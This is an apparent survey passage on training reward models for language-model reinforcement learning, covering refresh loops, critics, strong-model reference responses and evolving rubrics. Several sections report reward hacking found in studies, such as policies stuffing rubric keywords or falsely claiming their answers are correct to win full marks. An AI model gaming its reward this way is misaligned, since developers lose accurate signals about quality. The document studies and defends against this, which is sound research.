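If the developer samples labels using the old reward model's preference probabilities, the expected training loss is lowest when the replacement's probability q equals the old model's probability p. The falling function gives a nine-point answer a 12% chance of beating a seven-point one, so with enough of these labels, the best possible replacement also gives it 12%. If the developer instead always labels the response with the higher old-model score as better, the replacement becomes more certain of the same mistake. More samples from a better policy don't change this, because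 the labels contain no information that the old reward model lacked.

None of the methods above is quite this circular, since agreement among samples and the order of training add some information. But both signals come from the policy, and an overoptimised policy can give the same bad answer across samples or get steadily worse as training continues.

### Critics and criteria that change during training

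A check that doesn't depend on the old reward model can supply the missing information. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, used one to train Kimi K2 in 2025. On open-ended tasks, Kimi K2 judged pairs of its own responses against written criteria, a role Moonshot calls the critic. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept updating the critic with the current policy's responses to problems whose answers can be checked automatically. The results of those checks can contradict the critic's earlier judgments.

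The weak point of Moonshot's approach is the idea that better judgment on checkable problems would carry over to tasks that can't be checked, such as creative writing. It may well do so in part, but in the experiments on harmlessness data described earlier, a reward model's gains on one dataset didn't carry over even to another dataset on the same subject.

When a reward is based on written criteria, a developer can also update it by rewriting them, without training anything. In *AMARIS* (2026), a language model examines individual responses during training, along with the policy's size and training progress. It checks for signs of reward hacking, such as stuffing a response with the criteria's keywords, and determines whether the criteria need a "patch" to fix an error or an "upgrade" to a higher standard. If the reward has plateaued because every response earns full marks, an upgrade can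 separate the responses again.

In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a model writes the criteria by comparing the policy's current responses with a teacher model's. A verifier then marks each response as passing or failing each criterion, without seeing the teacher's response or knowing which model wrote the one it is marking. The reward is the weighted share of criteria passed. The policy update uses the same responses that informed the criteria, which avoids the delay in the usual refresh loop. However, new criteria are only useful if the model that writes them can recognise what a better response would contain.

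### One round late, and only what the policy writes

In the standard loop, the reward model for round k is trained on responses from πₖ₋₁ and then scores the responses the policy writes as it is trained into πₖ. Its scores become more reliable as the policy approaches the range of πₖ₋₁ and less reliable beyond it. Wolf and colleagues saw this pattern in every round, with the reward model's scores matching the gold scores best around the responses it had trained on and then drifting away again. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* found that refreshing a judge gained about four points on maths problems, but this was for a judge whose training responses came from generators that matched those in the test. A policy in training won't match the generator of its reward model's training responses for long.

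Shorter rounds reduce the delay, but each needs new labels, and changing the reward too often can worsen results. Ackermann and colleagues got better results retraining the reward model every 100,000 samples than every 25,000 or 50,000. They suspect that PPO's value function, a network that predicts the reward a response will get, needs time to adjust to each new reward model. A developer can also limit how far the policy moves in one round by measuring the KL penalty from the last policy whose responses people labelled. This limit may be part of why that change to the penalty helped Ackermann and colleagues so much.

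If the responses in later rounds are closer in quality, a developer also learns less from each label. Distinguishing a 55% preference from a coin toss takes about four times as many comparisons as distinguishing a 60% preference from one. A fixed labelling budget therefore produces less improvement with each round.

The loop may also settle on a bad reward model, or never settle. Wolf and colleagues borrow the idea of a stable model, which here means a reward model that would come out the same if someone trained a policy with it and then retrained it on that policy's responses. Such a model isn't necessarily good. The usual proof that repeated retraining reaches a stable model works only if small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's output, and PPO doesn't guarantee this.

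Anthropic's harmlessness data shows how this could happen. Suppose a policy has learned to refuse every harmful request in much the same words. Two sampled responses will both be refusals, and the label will record only which wording a worker slightly prefers. The retrained reward model still learns nothing about the "hostage negotiation" that Anthropic's researchers hoped for, so training on its scores won't push the next policy toward it. Asking workers to pick the better reply instead, as Bai and colleagues planned, wouldn't change this, because neither reply attempts the negotiation.

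Sampling with more randomness, or showing workers replies from several snapshots of the policy, makes a good reply more likely to turn up by chance. Once one does, later rounds of training can build on it quickly. But if the policy lacks the knowledge to write a certain kind of answer, such as a proof that needs an unfamiliar technique, that answer may never appear in the samples, however often the developer retrains the reward model.

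## Adding responses from stronger models to the preference data

A stronger model can often write answers that never appear in the policy's samples. In the running example, the policy's answers make two to five correct points. If a stronger model's answers make six to nine, labellers can compare a nine-point answer with a seven-point one straight away. A strong reference is an answer from a source better than the policy, whether a model or a human expert.

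Pairing the nine-point answer with a four-point one teaches the reward model to score strong answers well above weak ones. But the model can fit any number of these pairs by giving every strong answer the same high score, in which case its scores still plateau, only at a higher level. To learn which of two strong answers is better, it needs pairs in which both are strong.

### Recognising the author

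Suppose a stronger model writes one response in every pair, the policy writes the other, and labellers prefer the stronger model's response 95% of the time. A reward model that only detects the stronger model's style, such as its headings and frequent phrases, can reach 95% accuracy on held-out pairs. Its loss is about 0.20, compared with 0.69 for guessing, so there is little loss left for training to reduce. In reinforcement learning, though, the policy writes every response. This reward model would give higher scores to responses that looked more like the stronger model's, whether or not they were correct.

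One way to keep a reward model from judging responses by which model wrote them is to include pairs in which the stronger model's response is worse. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a mixture of 82,000 preference pairs, some of which pair a bad response from a stronger model with a good one from a weaker model. The developers had to get the stronger model to write badly on purpose, because otherwise the pairs would have been too easy for the reward model.

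Another way is to make both responses from the same text. Code-Preference-Pairs, one of the training datasets for the judge in *RightDiff* (2026), contains programs paired with copies that have had bugs inserted. Its creators also removed comments and other traces that would reveal which version has the bugs.

Pairs like these work better as a supplement than as a whole dataset. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) trained a separate reward model on each of 39 public preference datasets and averaged each model's scores over seven benchmarks. The model trained on Code-Preference-Pairs averaged 61.6, and the one trained on OffsetBias, from the work that inspired the reversed pairs in *Nemotron-Cascade*, averaged 57.9. The model trained on the best single dataset, a broad mixture, averaged 69.4.

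A developer can also test a finished reward model for this weakness by editing only the wording or format of a response. *DynaCF* (2026) makes such edits during training. If an edit greatly shifts the score gap between a pair of responses, or reverses the preference, the reward model is probably relying on a shortcut for that pair, and DynaCF changes the pair's weight.

### A test with Gemini's responses

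When one strong model writes both responses in a pair, a reward model can't pick the better one by recognising the author. Zhang and colleagues tested such pairs in an appendix to *Chasing the Tail*. For each of 5,000 medical prompts, they collected two responses from Qwen3-8B-Base, the policy's starting model, and two from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model. GPT-4.1 chose the better response in each pair. They trained one reward model on the Qwen pairs, one on the Gemini pairs and one on both, and then trained a policy with each.

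GPT-4.1 also compared the trained policies' responses with those of Qwen3-8B, a version of the base model that has had full assistant training and reasons before answering. A second measure was HealthBench, a medical benchmark that grades answers against expert-written criteria.

| Pairs used to train the reward model | Win rate against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's responses | 26.8% | 0.3036 |
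| Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses | 22.4% | 0.2798 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.3032 |

Replacing the policy's pairs with Gemini's lowered both the win rate and the HealthBench score. Adding Gemini's pairs to them raised the win rate but didn't change the HealthBench score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the extra pairs taught the reward model superficial features that a language-model judge favors.

That may be right, but the combined dataset also had twice as many pairs, which could explain part of the 3.9-point gain. With 1,000 test prompts, that gain is only about two standard errors. The reward models also made ten passes over their data, which encourages memorisation. And they were Llama models scoring a Qwen policy, a kind of mismatch that did a lot of harm in the PPO experiments by Malik and colleagues.

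A more basic limitation is that none of the three policies got near Gemini's level, and even the best lost 69% of its comparisons with Qwen3-8B. The reward models therefore ranked fairly weak responses throughout each run, and the one trained only on Gemini's pairs had seen no comparisons between responses like these. Pairs of excellent responses might help a policy more if it could already write good ones.

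The strong responses were about as useful for supervised fine-tuning as for training a reward model. Fine-tuning on two Gemini responses per prompt gave a win rate of 25.8% and a HealthBench score of about 0.30.

### Why large mixed collections do better

Other groups have trained good reward models almost entirely on responses from models other than the policy. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, gathered 63,967 prompts and had four models answer each, drawn at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 rated the answers for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, which produced about 340,000 pairs. The pool ranged from Pythia-12B to GPT-4 and included several sizes of the same model families. This was deliberate, so that one style of writing would appear at several levels of quality. (Using more generators for the same reason also helped in most of the DPO experiments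 by Curci and colleagues.)

A reward model trained only on this data agreed with people on 65.1% of pairs from WebGPT, a 2021 collection of human comparisons not used in its training. The best earlier open reward model in the comparison scored 62.6%. Adding three large human-labelled datasets to the training data raised the figure only to 65.2%. The WebGPT answers came from older models, so the result is evidence of how the reward model handles responses from unfamiliar models, but it is little evidence of how it handles responses from stronger ones.

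A collection this large contains a useful number of strong pairs even though nobody set out to collect them. Three of the 17 generators were leading commercial models of the time (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Bard). If two different models are drawn at random from the 17, the probability that both are among these three is 3/136, or 2.2%. At that rate, about 7,500 of the 340,000 pairs compare two of these models, more than the 5,000 Gemini pairs in the medical test. The collection also includes hundreds of thousands of comparisons at lower levels of quality, which the medical test's Gemini-only dataset lacked.

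Liu and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, gathering 40 million preference pairs from over 40 public sources and keeping 26 million to train their reward models. Language models wrote nearly all of the text they gathered. One of the reward models, with 8 billion parameters, scored 86.5% on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, where the differences are subtle. The earlier open reward model with the best average in their comparison has 70 billion parameters and scored 54.0% on the same pairs.

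It also worked in reinforcement learning. The table shows average scores over four chat benchmarks for two policies:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| RL with an earlier Skywork reward model (8B) | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| RL with the new reward model (8B) | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The new reward model started from a Llama model, but it helped the Qwen policy just as much. Perhaps training on such a wide range of responses makes it less important for the reward model and the policy to have matching starting models.

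Size can't fully explain the result. A reward model trained on all the public datasets together, without filtering, averaged 68.9, slightly below the model trained on the best single dataset. A model trained on HelpSteer3 alone, which has about 40,000 pairs, reached 68.2. *Skywork-Reward* (2024), an earlier project from the same company, deliberately limited its collection to 80,000 selected pairs.

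The labels made a large difference. In eight rounds, Liu and colleagues had people check a small set of pairs. They then used these as examples for language models that labelled many more. By the last round, an early version of the collection gave these average benchmark scores:

| Training pairs | Score |
|---|---|
| Original labels, no filtering | 72.2 |
| Filtered by language models and a reward model | 74.2 |
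| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus discarded pairs with reversed labels | 83.0 |

If reversing the labels of discarded pairs helps this much, many of the original labels must have been wrong. A preliminary reward model trained on about 290,000 of the curated pairs beat the previous best open reward model, which had almost nine times as many parameters.

*Llama 2* (2023) is weaker evidence. Meta added about 1.5 million public comparisons to its reward model's training data without harming the model, but didn't select them for having strong responses. The result mainly shows that outside data needn't harm a reward model that is also trained on plenty of the policy's own responses.

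Zhang and colleagues attribute the contrast with their own test to scale and diversity, which fits the evidence. They think a reward model can learn to generalise from other models' responses if it is trained on enough varied examples, but that fields such as healthcare rarely have that many.

Label quality probably matters too, since Liu and colleagues' filtered data did much better than the same data unfiltered. The medical test can't separate these causes. Separating them would require a test with, for instance, 5,000 pairs from many strong models, or several hundred thousand from Gemini alone.

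### Turning strong responses into criteria

Zhang and colleagues' own answer to the shortage of data is to use strong responses to write a rubric, a weighted list of yes-or-no criteria for one prompt. A language model called the verifier checks a response against each criterion, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns:

r(x, y) = Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and vᵢ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. Headings and a confident tone don't raise the score unless a criterion requires them, so with a rubric it should be possible to use a strong model's knowledge without rewarding its style.

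Rubric scores also carry more information than a preference label. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that rubric scores show which criteria each response met as well as which response wins, while a preference label shows only the winner. However, a rubric applies to only one prompt, and a reward model can score responses to any prompt.

A rubric can plateau like any other reward. Once every response meets all the criteria, they all get the same score. Zhang and colleagues therefore refine the rubric with the best responses available:

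1. GPT-4.1 writes an initial rubric from the prompt alone.
2. The current rubric scores a pool of candidate responses from strong models.
3. GPT-4.1 sees the two highest-scoring responses and looks for differences that the rubric misses.
4. It adds, rewrites, splits or deletes criteria to capture those differences.
5. The process returns to step 2 with the new rubric.

Each round therefore compares two responses that the previous rubric rated as the best.

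In a medical example, a young girl has repeated pain at the inner corner of the eye and has long used decongestants. She now has chills, double vision when looking sideways and a congested optic disc. Two responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly diagnose cavernous sinus thrombosis, a dangerous blood clot in the veins behind the eyes. The initial rubric has nine criteria worth 20 points in total. Both responses lose only the two points for a medical disclaimer, so they tie at 18.

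The refined rubric had twelve criteria worth 27 points. One new criterion gave two points for saying that urgent imaging is needed to confirm the diagnosis, and another gave one point for noting that other cranial nerves may be affected. Only one response earned these points, so it scored 25 and the other scored 22. Their rewards, which had been tied at 0.90, became 0.93 and 0.81.

The winner may not be the better answer. The losing response explains how an infection near the tear duct could have spread to the veins, but the refined rubric gives it no extra credit for that. The winner, at least as printed in the paper, doesn't mention the pain at the corner of the eye, the decongestants, or the other cranial nerves. It still got three points for linking the first two to the infection. The paper may have shortened the responses, but the example shows how much the scores depend on the verifier.

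Rubrics can also reward style. One criterion in the same project requires a clear separation between diagnosis, reasoning, alternative diagnoses and disclaimers. That may well help a reader, but many assistants also happen to lay out their answers this way.

### What the refined rubrics achieved

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with five versions of the rubrics. "Good" candidates came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, and "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The diverse version drew on 16 frontier models. Win rates are again against Qwen3-8B:

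| Rubric | Medical win rate | HealthBench score | Finance win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial, from the prompt only | 21.7% | 0.3004 | 37.2% |
| One good pair | 22.4% | 0.2912 | 39.1% |
| One great pair | 26.5% | 0.3163 | 42.2% |
| Four great pairs | 31.4% | 0.3348 | 48.9% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 34.4% | 0.3513 | 49.6% |

On general prompts, the win rate rose from 31.3% with the initial rubrics to 39.7% with the final version. Better responses raised it more than merely good ones, and repeated refinement raised it further. In longer runs, policies trained with the initial rubrics, or with rubrics refined on a single pair, peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained with the diverse rubrics declined much later.

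To see whether the rubrics had become better at ranking strong responses, Zhang and colleagues compared their verdicts with GPT-4.1's on 1,000 prompts. The stronger pairs came from Qwen3-8B and the weaker ones from Qwen3-8B-Base:

| Rubric | Accuracy on stronger pairs | Accuracy on weaker pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Initial, from the prompt only | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% |
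| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The improvement from 40.3% to 49.2% on stronger pairs is much larger than any on weaker ones. Ties counted as errors, so an accuracy below 50% isn't necessarily worse than guessing, but the improvement is hard to interpret. Suppose the initial rubrics tied on 30% of the stronger pairs and the refined ones on 15%. Both would then be right on about 58% of the pairs they separated, and the whole gain would come from breaking ties rather than from ranking more accurately. Breaking ties would still be useful in training, because the policy learns nothing from tied responses.

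GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, chose the winners in the win-rate tests and supplied the correct answers for the accuracy test. Zhang and colleagues used one model for all three, following Gao and colleagues, so that disagreement between judges wouldn't affect the comparison. The results therefore show how well a rubric conveys GPT-4.1's preferences, which people may not share.

On HealthBench, a more independent check, the best rubrics clearly beat the reward models from the appendix (0.35 against 0.30). But HealthBench also grades answers with a list of criteria, so it may favour a policy that has learned to cover as many checkable points as possible.

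*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained policies on medical and science questions and had three frontier models from different companies check the results. Even with a strong verifier, judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without a rubric preferred the model it started from. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

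A weak verifier gave wrong credit much more often than a stronger one. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria that the policy had newly learned to satisfy, according to GPT-4o-mini, the weak verifier. In the medical run, all three frontier models rejected 39% of these credits at the first check and 65% by the end. With a stronger verifier, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of all the wrong credits, the verifier accepted an answer that covered only some parts of a multi-part criterion.

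### Rubrics that change during training

A rubric written before training can't cover everything a policy will learn to do. In one run described in *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight responses eventually received full marks for 41.2% of prompts. Many of those marks weren't deserved, because the policy had learned to claim that its answers were correct. When a judge regraded responses with instructions not to reward such claims alone, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

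*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) adds criteria to the rubric at every training step. A language model compares responses from the current policy with responses from an earlier version and turns the differences into new criteria. Rezaei and colleagues prove that the error in the average policy update is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric. The proof assumes that the criteria already in the rubric are right, so it doesn't cover the harm from adding bad ones.

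When the method started from human-written rubrics, the new criteria raised the win rate on AlpacaEval from 46.4% to 55.0%. The length-adjusted win rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so longer answers probably account for much of the larger gain. The method can find new faults and small improvements, but it can't add knowledge that neither version of the policy shows, because no stronger model wrote any of the responses.

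Changing a rubric can also remove criteria that still work. *RARE* (Tian, Xu et al., 2026) replaces a criterion only when every current response gets full marks on it. Such a criterion adds the same amount to every score, so it has no effect on an algorithm that compares responses within a group. In a test on writing video scripts, the average score was 75.8 with this method and 72.0 with fixed rubrics. Two other methods of updating rubrics, adapted to the same task, did slightly worse than fixed rubrics.

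The method worked best when the new criteria penalised flaws seen in the current responses. Criteria that rewarded desirable qualities produced about half the gain. GPT-5.4 both wrote the new criteria and graded the final scripts, though people also preferred the results in blind comparisons.

Other projects differ in when they train the rubric writer. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains it together with the policy at every step, while *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) switches to training it when the scores stop distinguishing between responses.

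A simpler defence is to leave out a random part of the rubric at each step, so that the policy can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that omitting 30–50% of the criteria works best, with gains of up to 3% and 7% on two benchmarks outside the training data.

### Choosing a mixture

No experiment described here establishes the best mixture of policy responses and strong references, but the results suggest that the policy's own responses should make up a large share. In the reward-variance experiment, replacing half of the policy's pairs with other models' pairs lowered accuracy on the policy's responses by only two points and raised it on other models' responses by almost 13. Half is therefore a reasonable starting point, and each refresh should replace some of the older policy responses with new ones.

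The remaining pairs should come from several strong generators and include more than one kind of comparison:

| Pair | What it can teach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Policy against policy | Differences between responses the policy already writes | Nothing above the policy's range |
| Strong model against policy | How far above the policy's responses strong ones should score | Style may reveal the author |
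| Strong against strong | The order of the best responses | Hard to label, and less useful early in training |
| Bad response from a strong model against a good one from the policy | That a strong model's style isn't quality | Deliberately bad responses may look unnatural |
| Strong response against a copy with an inserted error | A specific distinction with a known answer | Natural errors may be different |

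Random sampling from a large pool produces few pairs of two strong responses, as the 2.2% figure for UltraFeedback shows, so a developer who wants them should collect them on purpose. The pairs should also vary in how much better one response is than the other. *ToolRM* (2025) balances its training pairs by source and by strength of preference, from slight to clear.

The reward model's own mistakes can be used to choose which pairs to add. Liu and colleagues tested their reward model on human-checked pairs, then searched the unlabelled pool for pairs similar to each one, retrieving more where the model did worse. If the model gave the right answer a probability p of 50% or less, they retrieved eight similar pairs. Otherwise they retrieved 8(1 − p), rounded up, so a pair that the model got right with 90% confidence led to one more. *RightDiff* uses a related rule when training its judge with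 reinforcement learning, keeping only pairs that the judge gets right in two to six out of eight attempts.

Pairs of strong responses need careful labelling. When Liu and colleagues' annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the reward model's average score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when the annotators were given notes on what a good answer to the prompt should contain, and 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and language models to check facts and run code. A budget for strong responses should therefore include money for checking them.

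The test set should contain pairs of strong responses from at least one generator not used for the training data. The labels should come from people or from a model that didn't label the training pairs. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs from one generator and pairs from two is useful, because much higher accuracy on pairs from two suggests that the reward model is recognising style. With 1,000 pairs, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a test set of a few hundred pairs could easily fail to detect a difference of three or four points.

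Even a good test set goes out of date as the policy changes. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* warns that a reward model's agreement on a fixed set of stories doesn't show that its preferences will be reliable on the stories a policy writes later. A developer should therefore add pairs from the latest policy to the test set after each round of training, and keep the old pairs to check that nothing has got worse.

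### When no stronger model exists

The developer of the strongest available model has no model that is better overall to collect responses from. Competitors' models may still be stronger on particular tasks, and a varied pool will contain some answers that are better than the policy's own. Otherwise, the strong reference responses have to come from extra computation or from people.

Best-of-n selection is the easiest source of stronger responses, and it supplied half of the better comparisons that improved Bai and colleagues' policy. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) extend this to a policy that grades its own responses. They first train a temporary "future" version of the policy, then use the best of its seven responses to each prompt as the preferred response if it scores higher than the current policy's best. The rejected response usually comes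 from the original model, which keeps a clear gap between the two.

After two rounds, Llama 3.1 8B won 29.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 19.7% after four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding with similar computation. But these pairs compare the best responses with some of the worst, so they provide little information about how to rank the best ones. The policy also chooses the preferred responses itself, so it won't choose excellent answers that it underrates.

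Longer reasoning can improve both responses and labels. Zhang and colleagues mention extended thinking as a source of strong responses, and their results give a rough idea of how much it could help. Before training, Qwen3-8B-Base won only 10.8% of medical comparisons with Qwen3-8B, which reasons before answering. Qwen3-8B had also received much more training, so reasoning explains only part of the gap.

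There is clearer evidence that a model labels responses more accurately when it reasons for longer. On JudgeBench, where one response in each pair is objectively correct, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 74.8% with low reasoning effort, 81.9% with medium and 86.2% with high, according to figures collected by Liu and colleagues. A developer could have the policy answer quickly, then have the same model reason for much longer to judge the answers.

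A model can also rewrite a response to fix its weakest part. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, finds the quality on which a response scored lowest and prompts the generator to make one targeted improvement. If the new version passes the same check, it becomes the chosen response in its pair. Fixing one identified flaw is often easier than writing an excellent answer from scratch. But if every chosen response is a rewrite and no rejected one is, the reward model may learn to recognise rewriting. Including some rewrites that made the response worse would help prevent that.

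Human experts can supply knowledge that no model in the project has, but writing criteria may be a better use of their time than writing full responses. Crowdworkers saw little difference between replies by Bai and colleagues' professional writers and those of a 2022 assistant. In Rezaei and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with human-written rubrics did better on seven of nine measures than those trained with rubrics by o3-mini. The expert rubrics, for problems in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics, averaged 18 criteria each, so writing them is still a lot of work.

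Experts and judges, too, will eventually face responses they can't evaluate reliably. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) improves rubrics by having a language model compare responses. It warns that the model may misjudge answers it can't verify, such as complex code, and suggests running the code. A test suite or a proof checker can show that an answer is right even if nobody involved could have written it, but someone still has to decide which of two correct answers is clearer or more useful.
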